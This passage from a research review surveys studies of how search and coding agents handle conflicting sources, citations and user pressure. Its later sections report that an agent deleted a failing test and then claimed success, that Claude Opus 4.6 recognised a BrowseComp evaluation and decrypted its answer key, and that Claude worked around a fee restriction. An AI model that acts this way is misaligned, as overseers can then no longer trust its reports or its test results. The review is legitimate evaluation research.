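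The more successful instruction included a warning that some documents might be high-level summaries that state an answer directly. If a summary conflicted with individual records, the agent was to follow the records. In this benchmark, the planted answer always comes from a summary and the correct one from records, so the instruction identifies the correct source in every task. The researchers therefore describe it as an attack-aware probe, not a defence.

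A fair test would include tasks where the summary is right and a record is wrong, for example because a clerk mistyped an arrival time, so that following the instruction would produce errors. It would also have to include false documents that look like records, since anyone who knew the rule could plant one. The 67% result still shows that GPT-5.4 can find and use the records when told what to distrust, so simple inability is unlikely to explain the 12%.

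### When the conflict involves the user

DRNoise has a right answer for every task, and the user never gets involved. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, tested agents in conversation with a simulated user. Its 238 tasks have three levels:

1. The user states something false about the world. In one task, the user wants the import tariff on sushi and believes that sushi comes from Korea. The agent should correct this before calling a tool.
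2. The user's details don't match the records of an online shop. The email address belongs to a customer, but the name is wrong. The agent should ask about the mismatch before revealing or changing anything.
3. The records themselves conflict. A contact has a current number and an expired one, and the user asks for the expired one. The agent should work out which record is still valid and act on that.

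To succeed, an agent had to identify the conflict explicitly without exposing or altering protected data. People checked the results. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | False premise | Mismatched identity | Conflicting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 51 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 73 | 57 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 38 | 46 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 12 | 23 |
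| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 51 | 19 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54 | 62 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68 | 38 | 67 |

A different model came first at each level. Gemini 3 Flash did best with conflicting records and worst with false premises. Each model attempted each task only once, so each score has a margin of error of around 11 points, but the largest gaps are far bigger. Lyu and colleagues designed the levels to become more complex, yet the average score rose from 37% at the first level to 46% at the second and 55% at the third. Contradicting a user seems to have been harder for these models than comparing records, but the levels also differ in subject matter and tools, which could explain the scores instead.

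The models often seemed to know the fact they failed to mention. On 27 tasks about the birthplaces of historical figures, the best result Lyu and colleagues report is seven successes, by Claude. Agents tended to reason correctly only after the user began to sound less sure. In the shop, it made no difference whether the false name resembled the real one, which suggests that many agents never compared the two.

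Some agents also abandoned a correct conclusion under pressure. GPT-5.1 worked out that a phone number marked "Not in Use" had expired, then used it anyway when the user insisted. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but an agent that warned the user before dialling might be behaving reasonably, because a wasted call does little harm. Revealing a stranger's address is more harmful, and for that case Lyu and colleagues recommend checking identity with ordinary software rather than the model.

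### Conflicts that more evidence can't settle

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) studies agents that keep notes about a user over many months. Its 541 cases involve 40 invented people, and each case leaves out the detail that would settle it. In 193 cases, a preference depends on the situation, which the question doesn't mention. In 121, the person keeps starting and abandoning a habit, such as a sleep schedule. In the other 227, sources disagree and it isn't clear which has authority. For example, someone filing an insurance claim has a written policy and a spoken promise of an exception.

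Since no answer is correct, two language models graded the responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria: noticing the conflict, explaining it, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing detail, and staying faithful to the notes. Even when given all the relevant notes, the best of five models scored less than 15 out of 20. Every model scored lowest on asking for the missing detail.

Habits that come and go were the hardest cases. Responses scored about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but only 0.7–1.0 for confidence and 0.7 for asking. They accurately described the person's changes of habit but still recommended a fixed plan, as if the latest change would last.

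An agent can't report a conflict if its memory keeps only one side. Yang and colleagues had four memory programs extract notes from long conversations. The best kept the whole conflict in 92% of cases and the worst in 46%. A search agent whose harness summarizes its history could also lose part of a conflict.

To address this, Yang and colleagues had the model choose an action before writing its response. It could commit to an answer, give a separate answer for each condition, ask a question, verify, defer, or suggest a trial the user could easily reverse. This made Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o better at matching their advice to the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got better at this but covered less of what mattered, so its overall result hardly changed.

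Every case in the test is unresolvable by design, so the test cannot penalize an agent that hedges even when the evidence is clear. A better test would also include resolvable cases and check whether the agent can tell the two kinds apart.

### A user's habits against a written procedure

Sources can also conflict about what to do. Many agents receive both saved notes about the user and written procedures from the developer, called skills. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, wrote 52 scenarios in which the two disagree. In one, the user just asks the agent to start a deployment. The notes give api.legacy.com as the address for the user's software, but the procedure requires api.v2.com.

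Pandey treats the sources as equally legitimate and records only which one the agent follows. In this scenario the sources aren't quite equally legitimate, because the procedure also states that the old system is out of date, which is a good reason to prefer the procedure.

Over 1,383 runs, three open-weight models did not consistently favor either the notes or the procedure. The models differed most when the notes forbade an action that the procedure required, such as altering a database without approval. Llama-3.3-70B followed the procedure in 97% of these runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. For conflicts about facts or methods, placing the procedure's text closer to the user's request made all three models follow it more often, by 6 to 28 percentage points. Layout can therefore change what an agent does, even though it doesn't indicate which source should take priority.

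Pandey then added a rule that the procedure must take absolute precedence. The two stronger models usually obeyed it, but Llama-3.3-70B still broke it in 13% of factual conflicts and 17% of format conflicts. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, still followed the user's notes in about 60% of conflicts over facts and methods.

Where the rule worked, it also weakened the user's prohibitions. GPT-OSS-20B had usually refused to take actions that the user's notes prohibited, but it took them in 90% of runs once the rule was added. A developer who adds such a sentence to resolve conflicting information about addresses and file formats might unintentionally remove a user's safeguards.

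In 89% of all runs, the agents didn't tell the user about the conflict. Of the 887 runs in which the model called a tool, 98.8% contained no text besides the call. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary agents because each run was a single exchange that could end with the tool call, while in a normal loop the agent writes to the user after the tool returns a result. The runs that did contain text are more informative, and 70% of those didn't mention the conflict.

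### Training agents to acknowledge conflicts

If agents ignore disagreements because training rewards only the final answer, a different reward might help. Zhao and colleagues, in October 2026, proposed grading an answer through a series of checks that ends at the first failure:

1. The main claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support it.
3. Those documents don't all trace back to the same origin.
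4. If the retrieved documents disagree, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer says which source claims what or, if there is no conflict, doesn't overstate the agreement.
6. When settling a conflict, it weighs the sources' authority, date and consistency.

They applied the checks to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which an automatic checker had marked correct. In 85 answers, the supporting pages traced back to too few independent origins. Another 32 (12.5% of the total) ignored a conflict, but this percentage understates the problem because answers that failed an earlier check were not tested for it. Of the 54 answers that reached this check and involved a conflict, 59% ignored the conflict, and only five passed every check.

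Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do the grading. On their benchmark of 1,160 constructed cases, it gave exactly the right grade 83.9% of the time, up from 38.3% before training. A much larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% but wrote over six times as much text per judgement, which would make it expensive to use on every training run.

They then trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from documents already retrieved, with the small grader as the only reward. A separate model graded 512 answers from before and after training.

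| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant citation | 186 | 20 |
| Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
| Sources not independent | 123 | 172 |
| Conflict ignored | 63 | 110 |
| Failed a later check | 73 | 156 |
| Passed everything | 25 | 50 |

The average grade, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose from 2.83 to 4.19 after training. Much of this gain came from greatly improved citation of sources. More answers ignored a conflict after training, partly because more of them reached the check for conflicts. Among the answers that reached it, the share that ignored a conflict fell only from 39% to 35%. These figures provide little evidence that training made the model better at noticing disagreement.

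The grader also doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and the model couldn't search again to settle a conflict. Still, checks like these could catch some errors that a final-answer reward misses. An answer that names Orison Fabrication and cites only the trade review would fail the second check, because it has a single source.

### Choosing between policies

The simplest policy is to side with the majority, and models already tend to do this. In Xie and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT gave its remembered answer 86% of the time when two of three passages supported it, but 30% of the time when two of three opposed it. Counting works if the sources are independent, but the Yuanbao answers show that several pages often repeat one origin. The result also depends on what the agent counts. In the Brindle task, many records together refute the false review, but only the review states an answer, so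 an agent that counted explicit answers would choose Orison. Votes can also be tied, as 28% were in Yang and colleagues' cases about preferences.

Preferring the newest source would solve most of KC-Bench's phone number tasks. It would do badly on past events, and on habits that come and go, where the latest entry may record only a temporary change. It probably wouldn't help with Orison either, because the false review is dated 31 March, after most of the events it describes.

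A source's authority is a better guide when the harness can verify it, for example by confirming that a record came from the company's own database. An official tone is easy to fake, and GPT-5.4 accepted a false audit report about as readily as a false trade review. A fixed ranking of sources is predictable, but Pandey's results show it can override a prohibition that nobody meant to cancel.

Tracing a claim back to the underlying records has the strongest experimental support, although the records in DRNoise are always right. It takes more searches, but rejecting a claim can take far fewer than finding the right answer. A single late shipment in March rules out Orison, but to establish that Brindle is the right answer, the agent needs Brindle's certificate, all three of its deliveries, and a reason to exclude every other supplier. An agent that is short of searches could just report that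 the published answer is wrong and the right one is still unknown.

Asking the user is useful when the user has the missing information, as with a seat preference or a mismatched name. It is less useful in research, since a user who asks which supplier qualified presumably doesn't know. The user may also be the source of the error, as in the sushi task.

Under any of these policies, the agent can also give its best answer and add that one source disagrees, so that the user can catch a bad choice. But reporting every trivial discrepancy would make the important ones easy to miss. Pandey suggests that ordinary software could compare the notes and procedures before the model runs and ask the user about any conflict. For search agents, a change in scoring may matter more. DRNoise scores only a single exact answer from each response, so an agent that named Orison and added that the shipping records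 contradicted the review would score the same as one that named Orison without looking at the records.

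## Audits, usage logs and case reports

Researchers planted the conflicts in the experiments on contradictory sources, so the results can't show how often agents meet such conflicts in ordinary use. Search logs, audits of finished reports and accounts of unusual runs come closer to ordinary use, but researchers have less control over what they observe.

### Fourteen million searches

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym between June and December 2025. DeepResearchGym is an open search service for research on agents that searches fixed copies of parts of the web. Its log contains each query, the time, the number of documents requested and the sender's internet address, but not the user's question, the model's reasoning or the answer.

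Ning and colleagues first had to group queries into search sessions. Time gaps alone were unreliable because agents can send several queries at once. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judge about 200,000 pairs of queries, and trained a classifier on its judgements. A program then compared each new query with the latest one in every open session from the same address. It added the query to the best match, or started a new session if no match was good enough or the gap exceeded ten minutes. This produced 3.97 million sessions, almost half of which had a single query. Of the rest, 90% had ten or fewer.

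GPT-5-nano also labelled about 339,000 moves from one query to the next. In the table, overlap is the number of documents that both searches returned, as a percentage of all the documents that either returned.

| Move | Example | Share of moves (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of aspect | "Headquarters of Oberoi Hotels", then "Parent company of Oberoi Hotels" | 37.1 | 7 |
| Repeat | "Handi-Snacks parent company", then "Who owns Handi-Snacks" | 32.2 | 78 |
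| Narrowing | "Recent climate data Durban", then "Average temperature in Durban 2025" | 21.8 | 23 |
| Broadening | "Key events that ended Hitler's dictatorship", then "Hitler's dictatorship" | 9.0 | 23 |

Almost a third of moves in the log were repeats, compared with 5% for the most repetitive agent in the BrowseComp-Plus study. That study used a different definition of a repeat, based on word overlap. The two Handi-Snacks queries share only one word in five, so under that definition they would have counted as a change of direction. But the difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the average repeat in the log had a word-overlap score of 0.82, close to the study's threshold of 0.85.

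Some of the repeats may come from training runs. The requests came from only 558 addresses, an average of about 26,000 per address, so many senders were probably running large experiments. A group of GRPO runs on one question would send similar queries from one address within seconds, and the program could merge them into a single session with many apparent repeats. Ning and colleagues removed extreme bursts of repeats and found little overlap with four benchmarks, but these didn't include HotpotQA or Natural Questions, which developers often use for training.

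The program may also have split up multi-hop searches. In the Norwick run, "Dagny Hollman biography" comes just before "organization established 1951 Harrowgate". The two queries share no words, and a classifier given only the queries could easily assign them to different sessions. Each one also looks like a simple request for a fact. GPT-5-nano labelled 89% of the multi-query sessions as fact-seeking and only 7% as reasoning, the category meant to include multi-hop questions.

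In fact-seeking sessions, the share of repeats reached 43% by the ninth step. Agents may repeat themselves more as a search goes on, or only the difficult searches may last that long.

### Why a search log can't show success

In a multi-hop search, a name from one result should appear in a later query. Ning and colleagues looked for this by rerunning the queries to recover the results, which the log had not stored. If $N$ is the set of new words in a query, leaving out common ones such as "the", and $C$ is the set of words in all earlier results from the session, their measure is

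$$\frac{|N \cap C|}{|N|}$$

Suppose an agent searches for "Halcyon Observatory delegation" and then for "Dagny Hollman biography". If the earlier results contain "Dagny" and "Hollman" but not "biography", the score is two-thirds.

The average was 54%. It is low partly because many repeats contain no new words and so score zero. Without the repeats, the average is about 70%. This is consistent with agents using what they read, but a long web page contains many words that an agent might have chosen anyway. Ning and colleagues don't compare the scores with those for unrelated pages, and they don't claim that the results caused the queries.

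A search can be going badly even when a query scores perfectly. The query "Ilsa Kalvane biography" also scores two-thirds if an earlier result names Kalvane, even though it leads to the wrong organization. On BrowseComp-Plus, marked documents let researchers check whether a query had found evidence. The DeepResearchGym log has no such marks, and agents don't produce the click data that researchers use to judge what people found useful. A repeated query could mean that the agent was stuck or checking a fact, or that the software had retried a request. A session that stops after two queries may have ended in a right answer, a wrong answer or a crash.

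Full transcripts can reveal false claims in an agent's final message. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success in about 2%. In one case, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The final message indicated success, but the transcript also contained the agent's note about removing the test. The 2% figure can't be applied to search agents, which do different work.

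### Checking reports against Wikipedia and their own citations

An audit starts from the finished report, so it can check what the user receives. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) told 11 research systems to write articles on 100 subjects without using Wikipedia. Each subject had a recent Wikipedia "Good Article", meaning one that had passed a review by other editors. Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted facts and statements from the articles, compared the systems' articles with Wikipedia's, and checked whether the cited pages supported the statements.

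The table covers the nine systems whose citations the researchers could extract. The last column gives the share of statements that cited the forbidden Wikipedia article.

| System | Contradicts Wikipedia (%) | Contradicts its own citation (%) | Citation supports statement (%) | Cites forbidden article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6 | 4.2 | 67.0 | 23.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.7 | 3.0 | 28.3 | 33.8 |
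| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.8 | 4.6 | 41.7 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 57.4 | 0.8 |
| Doubao | 9.8 | 4.7 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-3-max | 10.4 | 6.9 | 61.4 | 4.7 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 67.6 | 0.1 |
| Grok | 11.4 | 5.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 1.1 |

LangChain, an open-source research program, had the highest rate of contradicting Wikipedia but the lowest rate of contradicting its citations when it ran on GPT-4.1. A program can get this result by accurately repeating bad sources. For example, a report that names Kalvane as curator and cites the invented yearbook is wrong but agrees with its citation. A report can also be correct but contradict its citation, as when it names Hollman but cites the yearbook.

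Wang and colleagues suggest that LangChain with GPT-4.1 relied on bad sources in this way. But they also report that it cited very little, which is why few of its statements had support. A statement with no citation can't contradict a cited source, so the 2.9% is weak evidence that the system followed its sources. They praise the GPT-5 version for low rates of both kinds of contradiction, although it had the third-highest rate of contradicting Wikipedia of the 11 systems.

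The two rates may have different denominators. Wang and colleagues define both as shares of a report's statements, but for the comparison with Wikipedia they check the Wikipedia article fact by fact. Comparing systems within a column is therefore safer than subtracting one column from the other.

The differences in the Wikipedia column may also partly reflect which systems had read the reference article. The three systems that contradicted Wikipedia least were the three that most often cited that article, which they had been told to avoid. Wang and colleagues removed statements that cited it when they measured how many Wikipedia facts each report covered, but they don't say whether they did so for the contradictions. Even if they did, a system that had read the article could have repeated its facts while citing other pages.

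Contradiction was also much less common than missing support. For Gemini 3 Pro, cited pages supported 67% of statements and contradicted 4%, leaving about 29% neither supported nor contradicted. Some of the pages cited for that 29% may have been behind paywalls. These rates don't measure whether a report included any mention of disagreement among its sources.

### Unsupported statements and missing pages

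*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, comes closer to that question. It put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025. Of these, 168 were on debated subjects and phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for and one against. That is an easy standard to meet, yet the research modes gave one-sided answers to between 55% (GPT-5) and 95% (Microsoft's Copilot) of these questions. The audit examined only the answers and their sources, so it can't show whether the systems found only one side or found both and followed the wording of the question.

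For all 303 questions, GPT-5 also judged whether any listed source supported each relevant statement. In research mode, the share of statements without support was 12.5% for GPT-5, 53.6% for Gemini, 74.6% for YouChat, 90.2% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. YouChat and Perplexity had lower rates in their ordinary search modes, between 23% and 47%, which suggests that more searching doesn't guarantee better support.

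The exact figures should be treated with caution, partly because GPT-5 was judging its own product. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgements with human ones on 100 statements and found a correlation of 0.62. If half of the statements had support, GPT-5 and the humans would have disagreed on about one in five.

Perplexity's results are hard to reconcile. Its research answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations. Of the citations, 58% were accurate, so a typical answer had three or four accurate ones. But only about seven statements per answer counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, just one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Nearly all the accurate citations would then have to belong to statements the audit classed as irrelevant, such as introductions. Averaging over answers of different lengths could explain part of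 the mismatch, but the 97.5% figure is probably too high.

A citation can also fail because the page doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited links worked and searched for the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They counted a dead link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this test, 3.5% of links from OpenAI's research agent and 13.3% from Gemini 2.5 Pro's had probably never existed. They call these figures lower bounds, but the test also counts dead links to real pages that the archive never saved, which pushes the figures up.

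Rao and colleagues then gave three ordinary search models a tool for checking links. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, from 16.0% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5-nano used the same tool but ignored its clear evidence and kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. For the other models, the tool solved only part of the problem, since a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

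### An agent that worked out it was being tested

In these audits, the systems treated each question as an ordinary request. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped doing so in at least one run on BrowseComp, where it detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key, according to an entry in a public record of AI incidents, the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026).

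Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company rechecked its BrowseComp results in March 2026 with a better program for detecting cheating. Among the 1,266 questions, it found three more "unintended solutions" by a single agent and 11 by a team of agents. These totals include any improper route to an answer, such as finding a leaked copy, so the model could have identified the test in far fewer runs.

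Anthropic marked the three single-agent answers as wrong, which lowered the score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also blocked the leaks and repeated the 11 team runs, and eight of them still reached the right answer.

A single agent could use up to 10 million tokens on a question, and the harness summarised the agent's history each time its context reached 50,000 tokens. Most questions needed less than the full allowance, but the higher limit clearly improved accuracy on very hard ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens the flagged runs used.

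Opus 4.6 had revised a hypothesis about the task itself. A search agent normally works as if someone wants to know the answer and the evidence is somewhere on the web. BrowseComp's artificial questions give reasons to doubt this, and each failed search could add to the doubt. Once the agent concludes that the question comes from a test, it can search for the test's answers instead. The revision was correct and helped the agent find the answer, but it spoiled the evaluators' measurement.

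An experiment at OpenAI suggests that an agent's hypothesis about what a test measures matters more than the mere suspicion that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. The experiment studied safety decisions, so the size of the effect may differ for search.

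Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) also describes an agent taking unintended routes, as in the BrowseComp case. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction, such as a fee for access to data, instead of stopping.

One well-documented case can prove that a behaviour is possible. The Opus 4.6 run shows that search agents don't always take their questions at face value, and it revealed a weakness in BrowseComp that its designers and users can fix. One case can't show how common the behaviour is, because developers look hardest at runs that surprise them and publish the most striking ones. It also can't show what caused the behaviour. Finding the cause would require repeating the run with one thing changed, such as a shorter search or a less artificial question. Showing that a behaviour is rare takes many more runs. If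 evaluators checked 1,266 independent runs and found no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 420, at 95% confidence.
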